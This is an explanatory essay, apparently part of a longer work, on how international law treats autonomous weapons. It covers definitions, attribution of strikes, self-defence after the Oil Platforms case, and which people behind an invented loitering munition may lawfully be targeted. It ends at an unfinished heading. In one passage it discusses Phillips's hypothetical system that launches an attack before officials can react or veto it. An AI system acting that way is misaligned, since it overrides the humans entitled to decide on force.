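# Retaliation against those behind autonomous weapons, and how such weapons are stopped and made safe

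## What counts as an autonomous weapon, as retaliation and as disengagement?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including missiles that home in on enemy radar signals and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A newer kind is the loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Governments have debated rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. They have not yet agreed on a binding rule specific to these weapons.

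A person chooses the target of a rifle or a guided bomb. People build, approve, program and launch an autonomous weapon, but none of them chooses the specific target it hits. This makes it harder for the side under attack to work out whom it may strike in return. The side that launched the weapon needs ways to call it off, shut it down and keep others from using it. The two problems are related because responsibility for what the weapon did depends partly on who could still have stopped it.

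### The American and the Geneva wordings

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the Pentagon's requirements for autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, to use force on, and engaging means using that force. The word "can" makes the definition depend on what the weapon is able to do, not on what it did in a given attack. Because of the word "further", a weapon still counts as autonomous however much people decide beforehand, including the area, the time and the kind of target. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The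 deadline fell in early September 2026, so a newer edition may have replaced the 2023 wording.

The Geneva wording comes from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where national delegations do the drafting. Its first versions stayed close to the American definition. The text of July 2024, which the campaign group Article 36 reproduced in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a weapon system that can select and engage a target after activation without further intervention by a human operator. By December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had dropped the mention of activation and added the verb "identify". It covered a combination of weapons and other technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out any of those tasks. The delegates' notes add that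 a system still fits the description even if a human operator set the parameters of the target, and even if its users can employ it without killing anyone.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the new wording, which adds that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The phrase grew out of an old dispute over the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States are among the states that want to keep that word, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical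 Will. Lundgren and Wood doubt that the new phrase excludes much, and they seem right, because even a system that fires only at missiles can kill people if the debris lands on a town.

None of this is law yet. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording is descriptive and can change later. In November 2026 the CCW's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

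Both definitions are broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that the American one includes purely mechanical devices as well as sophisticated ones, and on its face even covers landmines, though a separate clause on the directive's scope excludes them. Some governments have chosen narrower definitions. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that this sort of definition prejudges the debate. A broad definition is less restrictive than it may seem, because it is not a ban. Several delegations in Geneva stressed that a weapon can meet the description and still be lawful. The broad definition is also more useful for questions of who is to blame and how to stop the weapons,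 because a crude seeker that picks its own target leaves the same gap between the people and the target as a sophisticated one.

### Remote control, supervision and advice

An armed drone flown by a pilot on another continent is remotely operated, not autonomous. The pilot watches the video feed, chooses the target and fires, so a human selects the target just as one would from a cockpit.

The Pentagon also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which automate much of the work but attack only what an operator has selected. It includes homing missiles that steer themselves to a chosen ship and munitions that an operator sends against a "specific target group". The Pentagon's example of such a group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. A particular model of tank does not qualify, because it is a type of target and not a group that someone has selected. The Council on Foreign Relations'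 *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* noted that, under the directive's earlier edition, a loitering munition is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for the right moment to hit a target a person has already designated. The same munition becomes one if it is instead given a type of vehicle to look for and an area to search.

The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because their attacks go ahead unless a person steps in. Supervision lets that person end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. How useful supervision is depends on how long the person has to act and whether the link to the weapon works.

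Software that only recommends targets is a different case. It may sift sensor data, flag a building and rank it above others, but a person decides whether to attack. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can cue and rank targets as long as the operator keeps that decision. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-driven kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This has some merit when an officer approves suggestions faster than anyone could check them. But even then an identifiable person has chosen the target, however badly, which is not the case with an autonomous weapon.

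### An invented munition and the people behind it

The later arguments use a made-up example, a loitering munition that can stay in the air for 60 minutes and searches a 10 km by 10 km area. Its target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which it will apply force, describes military radar vehicles. A radio link connects it to an operator.

A commander chooses the square and the hour of the attack, and an officer loads the target profile. The operator launches the munition, which flies to the square and circles. If its sensors detect something that fits the profile, it begins a 15-second dive. The operator can call the munition off without rushing during the search, but once the dive begins, they have at most 15 seconds to see what lies below, judge it and get a command through.

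This is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. No operator has selected what the munition hits in the American sense, because "radar vehicles" is a type of target rather than a specific group. Under the Geneva definition, it doesn't matter that people wrote the profile. The wording about loss of life also applies, because radar vehicles have crews. The radio link makes the munition operator-supervised if 15 seconds is enough time to prevent unacceptable damage, which seems doubtful.

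Seven people stand behind it.

| Person | Part in the attack |
|---|---|
| Approving official | Cleared this type of munition for service, perhaps years before |
| Commander | Orders the launch; fixes the square, the hour and the kind of target |
| Officer who loads the target profile | Turns the commander's order into settings for the sensors and software |
| Operator | Launches the munition, watches the link and can send an abort |
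| Civilian field engineer | Works for the manufacturer at the launch site; repairs munitions and installs updates |
| Company developer | Writes the recognition software in an office far from the fighting |
| Factory worker | Assembles the munitions |

The commander holds targeting authority, the power within a chain of command to decide what the force may attack, but chose only a kind of target and an area. More than one official may have to approve the weapon. The US Department of Defense requires three senior officials to agree before formal development of a new offensive weapon of this sort, and three again before fielding. The developer may never learn that the launch took place.

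### Four things called retaliation

Suppose the munition destroys a radar vehicle and kills its crew, and the state that lost them hits back. That is retaliation in the everyday sense, but legally it could be any of several acts with different rules.

- An ordinary attack in an ongoing war is a strike on a lawful target by one party to the fighting against another.
- National self-defence is a state's use of force against an armed attack on it, which Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves as an exception to the general ban on force between states.
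- A belligerent reprisal is an act in war that would normally be unlawful, which a party commits, under strict conditions, to make the enemy stop its own violations.
- A countermeasure without force is a breach of some peaceful obligation, such as a suspended trade agreement or a freeze on government funds, by which an injured state presses the wrongdoer to return to compliance.

Much of what newspapers call retaliation during a war is legally just another attack. A state does not need a grievance to attack a lawful target. The state that lost the radar vehicle may bomb the commander's headquarters the next morning, and it could have done so the day before, when no munition had been launched. It does not have to show that the headquarters was connected to the loss of the vehicle. That loss was not itself a legal wrong if the vehicle was a lawful target and the attack followed the rules.

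Conversely, a grievance does not by itself make an unlawful target lawful, though people find this harder to accept. If the munition had hit a bus and killed thirty passengers, the villages of the state that launched it would be as protected as before. So the legal label matters most when no war is under way and a state needs a justification for using force at all, or when somebody wants to strike a target that the law would otherwise put off limits.

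The categories can overlap. A state that answers a first strike in self-defence has a reason to use force, but the rules on attacks still determine what it may hit.

### The rules every attack must meet

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to both the munition's dive and the retaliatory strike. Its basic rules on attack are distinction, proportionality and precaution, which appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. States outside the protocol accept the core of these rules as customary law. The Geneva delegates repeated in the GGE on LAWS text that autonomous weapons must comply with all of them, and that the duties fall on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

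Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the hostilities, and at military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. An army's air-defence radar clearly qualifies. A weapon with a poorly written target profile might mistake a weather service's radar truck for one, though the truck is ordinarily not a military objective.

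The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, wants to reduce the risk of such mistakes. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carried troops for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC would also prohibit target profiles that represent people. The invented munition is therefore among the less disputed autonomous weapons, so the difficulties it raises are not due to an outrageous choice of target.

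Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm to civilians that the attacker should expect would be excessive beside the concrete and direct military advantage. A radar vehicle in an empty field and the same vehicle next to a block of flats can match the profile equally well and still call for opposite decisions. (Self-defence has a proportionality test too, but it measures a state's response as a whole against what the state needs to do to end the attack on it.)

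Precaution requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For the munition, they do much of this work before launch, when they choose the square, the hour and the profile, but they can cancel the attack only after launch.

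### Aborting, ending, disarming, deactivating, destroying, recovering

"Stopping" a weapon, like "retaliation", can mean several things. Aborting an attack means calling off a particular dive, so the munition pulls up and may keep searching. Ending a mission means the munition stops searching for good and flies to a landing place or another chosen spot, possibly with a live warhead. Disarming makes the warhead unable to explode on impact or command, though the munition may still be in the air. Deactivating switches off the munition's search and attack functions. Destroying breaks the weapon up, often with its own explosive. Recovering means the force physically gets the munition back, in whatever condition.

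Official texts use these words less strictly. The US Department of Defense refers to terminating an engagement, disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways, and deactivating single functions. The December 2025 draft from Geneva pairs timely deactivation with mechanisms that work without an operator. Among such mechanisms, self-destruction blows up the munition, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation disables it when a vital part, such as the battery, runs out for good.

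These differences matter in practice. If the operator aborts the dive after ten seconds because the truck turns out to belong to the weather service, the munition is still armed, airborne and searching for a target that fits its profile. If it later lands in a field with a dead battery, it can no longer attack, but its explosive charge is still a danger to a farmer who finds it, and an enemy soldier who finds it may also obtain a copy of the target profile.

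## Which state may be answered with force when no person chose the target?

When an autonomous weapon destroys a radar vehicle belonging to a state at peace, that state may respond with force in self-defence only if it has suffered an "armed attack". Otherwise its response would breach Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which bans force between states. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003), the UN's court for disputes between states, required a state claiming self-defence to show that the state it struck was responsible for an attack on it, that the attack was grave enough to count as an armed attack, and that the force used in response was necessary and proportionate.

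None of this requires that a person chose the target. But when a weapon is autonomous, the launching state can more easily claim that it did not intend the strike or that the strike was not its act, and the victim may have little evidence to disprove either claim.

### Whose act was it?

The rules on attribution come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. Under Article 4, a state answers for the conduct of its organs, including its army. If the commander, the officer who loads the target profile and the operator are soldiers, their launch of the munition is the state's act, even though none of them picked the vehicle it hit.

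Article 7 also makes the state responsible for soldiers who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. If the officer loads a broader target profile than the commander ordered, or the operator launches an hour early, the victim doesn't have to work out which of them was at fault. Article 7 would not cover a soldier who stole a munition to settle a private quarrel, because he would no longer be acting as a soldier.

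Article 8 covers private parties. A state answers for them when they act on its instructions, or under its direction or control, so a company that launches munitions into squares the defence ministry chose acts for the state. A militia's acts are harder to attribute. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the Court required "effective control" of particular operations before it would attribute the acts of the contra rebels to the United States, which had trained, armed and financed them. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. On the Court's approach, a state that gives a militia a crate of loitering munitions does not commit the strikes that follow unless it directs them. That result is questionable if the state also loaded the target profile, because it has then decided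 much more about what the militia will hit than a supplier of rifles would.

A strike by an autonomous weapon can be attributed to the state whose soldiers decided to launch it. Attribution requires human conduct, and the decision to launch is enough. Otherwise a state could escape responsibility by giving its weapons more autonomy. A launching state might still try to argue that the machine acted and the state did not. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, lists possible grounds for this defence: the manufacturer was at fault, hackers had put the weapon beyond any commander's intent, or the weapon exceeded its authority. Leys predicts that states will find the argument convenient, but does not endorse it. Legal scholars have also discussed whether a strike can be the weapon's own "act", a question that Gaeta examines for the most intelligent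 systems in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, but attribution to the state does not depend on the answer.

### How grave the attack must be

The Court reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. A state that suffers something less may demand reparation or take countermeasures that don't involve force, but it may not strike back. The United States has long rejected this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. The lower limit of an armed attack is vague. In 2005 a commission that decided claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia held that "localized border encounters between small infantry units" fall short, even when people die. A single munition that kills one vehicle's crew is close to that level.

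Leys raises a more radical doubt, that a strike no commander directly ordered might never count as an armed attack. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack but supplying them with arms cannot, and on a rigid reading an autonomous weapon is only equipment. Leys sees some support for this reading in the Court's treatment of naval mines. It seems wrong, because a supplier of arms leaves the decision to use them to someone else, whereas a state that launches its own munition has used it. The Court also did not rule out in *Oil Platforms* that the mining of a single warship could be enough.

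### The mine that hit the *Samuel B. Roberts*

A naval mine is an early example of a weapon whose target no person chooses. A crew decides where to lay it, and it hits whichever ship sets it off. In 1988 Iran and Iraq were laying mines in the Persian Gulf during their war, while the US Navy escorted American-flagged merchant ships through it. On 14 April the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* was returning to Bahrain from escort duty when it hit a mine. The explosion injured ten sailors, one of them seriously, and badly damaged the ship, but nobody died and the ship stayed afloat.

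Over the next few days, Belgian, Dutch and American forces found more mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers. The numbers matched a series found on mines aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian vessel that the Americans said they had caught laying mines the year before.

On 18 April the United States responded with Operation Praying Mantis. Shortly before 8 a.m. its forces warned the people on the Salman oil complex, a group of seven connected platforms, that an attack was coming. Some began to leave and others opened fire. American ships, warplanes and helicopters then attacked the complex, and boarding parties set off explosives on some of the platforms. At about 8.15 warships and helicopters attacked the Nasr complex after a similar warning and almost completely destroyed its central platform. According to the Court, the operation also destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft.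 The United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence, and that Iran had laid the mines in shipping lanes it knew American ships used.

Iran took the United States to court, and the judgment came fifteen years after the mining. The United States had the burden of proof because it was claiming self-defence. The Court would not assign responsibility to Iran or Iraq based only on which was more likely to have done it. Both countries had been laying mines, so the Court found the serial numbers "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and held that the United States had not shown an armed attack by Iran.

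The American case would have failed even with better proof. The Court described necessity as a "strict and objective" test that leaves a state no discretion. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested to the judges that it had not seen attacking them as necessary. The judges also considered the attacks on the platforms as part of the wider operation, Praying Mantis. They found that neither the whole operation nor the destruction of the platforms was a proportionate response to damage to one ship by "an unidentified agency", with no loss of life. Iran won no damages either, because the Court found that the attacks had not breached the trade treaty under which Iran had sued.

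*The Oil Platforms Case*, a legal commentary, criticises the ruling for dealing inadequately with the law of self-defence. Judges Kooijmans, Buergenthal and Owada wrote separately in favour of some allowance for a state's reasonable judgement. It is also uncertain how much evidence would have been enough. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds the beginnings of an implicit standard in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, but argues that the Court's later judgment in *DRC v. Uganda* made the standard unclear again.

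The passages that raise the most difficulty for autonomous weapons concern other incidents that the United States had cited. In October 1987, a missile struck the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag. The Court observed that a missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at that ship, but was "simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters". A mine struck another American-flagged ship, the *Bridgeton*, and the Court said that nobody had established a "specific intention" to harm that ship or other US vessels. If specific aim were always required, a strike by an autonomous weapon could hardly ever count as an armed attack, because such weapons are designed to hit some target in an area.

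That probably reads too much into the judgment. The Court asked whether incidents in a crowded sea amounted to an attack on the United States in particular, and it did not apply the phrase to the *Samuel B. Roberts*. If a commander sends the invented munition, with a profile of military radar vehicles, into a square inside a neighbouring country, the commander is clearly aiming at that country. The passages matter more in international waters or a disputed border zone, where a weapon might encounter the forces of several states.

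### Must the state have meant it?

Most writers hold that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it uses force intentionally. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that no intent is needed. This dispute is about the "use of force", a wider category than armed attack. But an event that isn't a use of force cannot be an armed attack either, so requiring intent for a use of force would also rule out self-defence against accidents.

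Buchan separates three versions of the intent requirement, which lead to different results for the invented munition. The table shows whether each strike would breach the ban on force.

| Strike | Intent to hit that target | Intent to use force on that country | Intent to use force on anyone | No intent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys a neighbour's radar vehicle, as planned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
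| Mistakes the neighbour's weather truck for a radar vehicle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strays over a border and hits a third country | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Launches itself through a technical fault | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of the few writers who discuss this in detail conclude that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force against the country in question. They point out that the article grew out of the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and that pursuing a policy is deliberate. They add that the related rules against threats of force and coercive intervention also require intent.

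Their main evidence from practice is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An American aircraft hit the embassy during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia because the mission relied on an outdated map, killing several Chinese nationals. China called the bombing a gross violation of its sovereignty but never expressly accused the United States of breaching the ban on force. These writers infer that a strike meant for one country is not a use of force against another. On their view, the third country in the table has suffered an accident that may call for compensation, but not an attack.

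Buchan replies that the Charter's ban is wider than the Pact's and that related rules can have different requirements. China also said that NATO must take responsibility "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq spoke of a violation of the Charter. More recently, none of the government statements on cyber operations that Buchan surveyed makes intent a condition, and Australia and New Zealand count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". Haataja, in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, also concludes that intent is not required, using the example of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet spread unintentionally to computers in other countries, and Haataja argues that if it had caused similar damage there, that would also have been a use of force.

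Belgrade is weak evidence for either side, since no government said which rule it had in mind. But Buchan makes a good practical argument that requiring intent would leave victims unprotected in exactly the cases where autonomous weapons go wrong, and that victims could rarely prove what a state had intended anyway. He still requires that the state caused the harm in the legal sense, which depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, so a state would not be responsible for everything that follows from a launch.

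Not every malfunction would justify force, because the victim would still have to show that the strike was grave enough to be an armed attack and that force was necessary. Force would not be necessary if the strike was an isolated fault that had already ended, because there would be no attack left to repel.

States may welcome this way of backing down. In 2019 President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" Iranian commander had shot down an American drone by mistake. Leys thinks that "war torts", in which a state pays for the harm its autonomous weapon caused without accepting moral blame, could also help leaders back down.

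### Four strikes by one munition

Suppose state A sends the invented munition into state B in peacetime, and it works as intended, destroying a radar vehicle and killing the crew. The strike is A's act and clearly intentional, so the remaining doubt is whether hitting one vehicle is grave enough to count as an armed attack. If it is, and more munitions are on the way, B may use the force needed to stop them, for instance against the launch site. Whom B may lawfully kill there is a separate question. If A has finished and no further attack is expected, a retaliatory strike is not self-defence.

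Now suppose that A is at war with B, and a navigation fault carries the munition over the border into neutral state C, where it destroys one of C's radar vehicles. A might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to obey the law. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state cannot use that excuse if it helped bring the event about or accepted the risk, and an army that flies loitering munitions near a border despite a known navigation problem has done both. Even so, if A promptly admits the fault and grounds the munitions, C does not need to use force. A second or third stray munition would change this, because C could not be expected to tolerate alleged malfunctions indefinitely.

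On 3 July 1988, less than three months after the mining, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its crew had relied on the ship's computerised Aegis defence system and mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Iran told the Court that a mistake would not have made the act any less unlawful. The United States and several other governments suggested that an honest mistake might excuse a state. Leys finds little legal support for that, since force cannot be necessary to answer an attack that never happened. By the same reasoning, if C is hit by an autonomous strike and bombs the wrong country in response, C may itself have broken the ban on force, even if it sincerely believed the evidence.

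A takeover makes that error more likely. If intruders seize the munition's radio link and steer it into C, the strike belongs to whoever was in control. That is state D if the intruders were its soldiers or acted on its instructions, and no state if they were criminals acting for themselves. A did not attack C, though it may have to answer for its negligence in leaving the link open. The Court made a similar distinction in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. It also rejected Britain's claim that self-help justified sweeping the mines without Albania's consent.

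D might instead alter what the munition's sensors detect. Buchan describes an attacker who puts stickers on a civilian object so that the recognition software classifies it as military. A still launched the weapon, so D's interference does not by itself remove A's role in the attack. A would have even less of an excuse if D had corrupted the software before A tested it and competent tests would have exposed the problem.

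### What the wreckage can prove

In the first hours, C may have only fragments of a munition that A is known to own. The fragments are evidence of who built and bought the weapon, but not of who was controlling it. The Americans had much the same problem with their serial numbers. It is even harder to tell from the outside whether the weapon was acting autonomously.

The best-known example is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, when forces of the internationally recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

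The panel did not say that a machine had, for the first time, killed people on its own initiative, although many newspapers took its report to mean this. It published no evidence that a Kargu-2 had selected its own target on a particular occasion, or that one had killed anybody. It also wrote that the weapons had engaged the troops "remotely", which seems inconsistent with full autonomy. The manufacturer, STM, has since said that the drone attacks only on an operator's command. The report is weak evidence that the drone ever chose whom to attack, though it is good evidence that the drone was in Libya.

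A victim acting in self-defence has to prove who was responsible for the attack, but not that the weapon was autonomous. How the drone was operating matters if the launching state pleads a malfunction, but the records that would settle the question are usually held by that state or lost. Leys points out that a munition which dives into its target can destroy its own data, and proposes an "orange box" rule to preserve the record of each decision to strike. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, go further and consider use lawful only if people can trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the humans responsible. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court let Britain rely more freely on inference because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lay. A similar allowance would make sense when one state has exclusive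 control of the logs.

### Who decided to go to war?

Just war theory, the tradition of moral argument about when war is justified, holds that only a proper authority, normally a legitimate state, may decide to start a war. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) argues that a fully autonomous system cannot meet this requirement. Phillips imagines a state deploying such a system in peacetime to watch for threats from armed groups abroad. The system detects an imminent attack, judges that diplomacy cannot prevent the attack, and strikes before officials can react. It may be right about the threat and keep civilian deaths to a minimum, but the government knew nothing of the operation, so Phillips asks who went to war.

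One reply is that the government decided when it deployed the system. It authorised the machine to protect its interests, and that authority holds even if the government did not foresee each fight. Phillips concedes that the law of state responsibility gives this some support. But he doubts that the keenest advocates of such weapons can use the reply, because they want machines to enforce justice impartially rather than carry out a nation's political will. He also argues that authority includes the power to refuse. The society in whose name a war is fought should be able to veto it, and so should the people it is supposed to help, such as the Kuwaitis in the Gulf War. Nobody can veto an attack that the machine has already begun. Phillips leaves open whether states should ban these systems or give up the requirement of authority, and remarks that a sufficiently competent machine would hardly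 have started the Iraq War.

The reply is convincing for the invented munition because a commander chose the square and the hour, and the permission lasts 60 minutes at most. Phillips directs his objection at systems that states deploy before any fighting, with no particular objective. The objection is stronger against a system that stands guard for years, because the government that switched it on may have left office by the time it fires. How much stronger depends on whether the current government can still call off the system. In law, though, if a state's armed forces switched on a machine that starts a war, the attack is attributable to that state even if nobody decided on the war.

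## Which people behind the weapon may lawfully be attacked, and for how long?

Suppose states A and B are at war, and A's autonomous munition has just destroyed one of B's radar vehicles. B's commanders want to know which of the seven people behind the munition they may lawfully kill. For soldiers the answer depends on membership of the armed forces, and for civilians on what they are doing at the time. The weapon's autonomy makes no difference for soldiers, but it matters for civilians because much of the work of choosing a target now happens before launch, and civilians may do some of it by writing, loading and repairing software.

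### Soldiers

Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), an enemy may attack members of a state's armed forces whatever they are doing, including clerks, signallers and supply troops as well as infantry. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) repeats the manual's examples of soldiers queuing for a meal, relaxing or asleep. So B may kill the commander, the officer who loaded the target profile and the operator in their barracks a month after the strike, along with an army clerk who has never seen the munition. The exceptions are medical staff, chaplains and anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness).

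Under the ICRC's position, set out in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), membership in the armed forces ends when a soldier leaves active duty and returns to civilian life. If the official who approved the munition years ago is a serving general, B may attack him at any time. If he has since retired, he is a civilian, even though the army still relies on his approval to launch munitions.

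Melzer adds that an attacker should use no more force than the situation requires, even against a lawful target. The military lawyer W. Hays Parks disputed this in an article whose title called that part of the guidance "legally incorrect".

### Members of armed groups

A rebel group has no official roll of members and often no uniforms. Melzer therefore counts a person as a member of the group's armed wing if they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. B may attack such a person at any time, even before their first operation. If the group owned the invented munition, the fighter who regularly launches it would qualify. A person who only smuggles in the batteries or maintains the group's stock of munitions would not, nor would its fundraisers or general trainers.

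Krebsbach, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, objects that this favours the rebels. An enemy may bomb a state's army mechanic in his sleep, but not a rebel mechanic who does the same work. Krebsbach would treat anyone who formally or continuously performs the functions expected of a member of a state's forces as a combatant. The American manual also goes further than the ICRC. Maddocks explains that it classes members of an armed group fighting a state as "unprivileged belligerents", whom the enemy may attack like soldiers but who lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution.

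Krebsbach is right about the inequality, and Melzer himself worried that "farmers by day and fighters by night" would gain an advantage over regular troops. But an army can recognise an enemy mechanic by his uniform. When a group wears no uniforms, attackers would have to guess who cooks, repairs or carries for it, and they would kill some people who had nothing to do with the group.

The functional test also applies to a state's contractors. According to Melzer, a contractor ceases to be a civilian if the state has in practice given them a continuous combat function, regardless of how their contract describes them. A civilian who prepares every attack may have such a function, but the field engineer does not acquire one merely by working beside soldiers.

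### Three tests for a civilian's conduct

Everyone else is a civilian, whom an enemy may not attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties do not define that phrase. The ICRC held five expert meetings on it between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 lawyers, officials and officers, and then published guidance that gives its own view and does not bind any state. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests.

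- Threshold of harm: the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. A shot that misses still passes, because likely harm is enough.
- Direct causation: the act must directly cause that harm, or be an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act must be to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another. A thief who steals army fuel to sell it fails this test.

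Melzer explains direct causation as harm brought about "in one causal step". This excludes work that only builds up a side's capacity to do harm, including research, weapons design, production and most transport, however indispensable that work is. People who make ammunition are therefore not taking a direct part in hostilities, even though an army cannot fight without it. One of several lookouts at an ambush does take a direct part, though the ambush might have succeeded without him. Melzer even leaves out someone who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop, and counts only those who plant it or set it off.

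Taken literally, the one-step rule would mean that most of the people involved in a modern attack take no direct part in hostilities, so the guidance treats a joint operation as a whole. Melzer gives the example of a drone strike, which may involve specialists who fly the drone, people who mark the target with a laser, aircrews who gather data, others who control the missile, radio operators and a commander. Few of them cause the harm on their own, but all take a direct part in hostilities because each contribution is integral to a particular attack.

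The invented munition needs fewer of these people, because nobody marks the radar vehicle or decides when to fire at it. But people did part of that work hours, weeks or years earlier, when they prepared the target profile and developed the recognition software. The dispute over civilians is mostly about whether those people resemble the drone crew, who contribute to one attack, or the weapons designer, who contributes to attacks in general.

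A civilian's private intentions are usually irrelevant to the nexus test, and even someone whom an army has forced to take part can become a target. Melzer makes an exception for people who do not know they are taking part, such as a driver unaware that his truck contains a remote-controlled bomb. The same exception would seem to cover a technician who installs a target profile believing it is a map update.

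### Schmitt's objections and the American test

Schmitt (2010), a law professor who wrote a paper for the ICRC's expert meetings, accepts the general scheme but thinks it protects too many people. He calls the one-step rule confusing because gathering intelligence on the battlefield is undeniably direct participation, yet somebody may have to combine, analyse and pass on the information before it harms anyone. He would ask only whether the act was integral to an operation, and would apply this test to individuals acting alone as well as to joint operations.

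Schmitt argues that few states would hold back from attacking people while they assemble a roadside bomb, since there might never be another chance to stop it. The experts had split over this case, and nearly all of those who had military experience, or who served governments then at war, held Schmitt's view. But he agrees that a worker in a distant ammunition factory, who does not know how, where or when anyone will use the ammunition, is not a lawful target.

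Schmitt also wants to count acts that strengthen one's own side, not just those that hurt the enemy. Someone who repairs a damaged runway so that aircraft can take off does little direct harm to anybody, but the enemy has good reason to stop the work. He would include only work that serves specific operations, or types of operation, in the fairly near future, which excludes general recruitment and fundraising.

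The American test is wider still. Under the 2016 edition of the manual, which Krebsbach quotes, civilians also take a direct part in hostilities through acts that "effectively and substantially" contribute to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. Krebsbach asks how far "sustain" extends, which is a fair question because it could cover a great deal of ordinary supply work.

The manual has since moved towards the ICRC on cases of doubt. According to the 2016 edition, customary law contained no presumption that a person is a civilian. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a 2023 revision of the rules for deciding whether a person is a lawful target. Commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the information they have, weighed in good faith, indicates otherwise. This presumption also applies when it is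 unclear whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Melzer wants the same presumption, but Schmitt would resolve grey areas in favour of finding direct participation.

### The munition's chain under each reading

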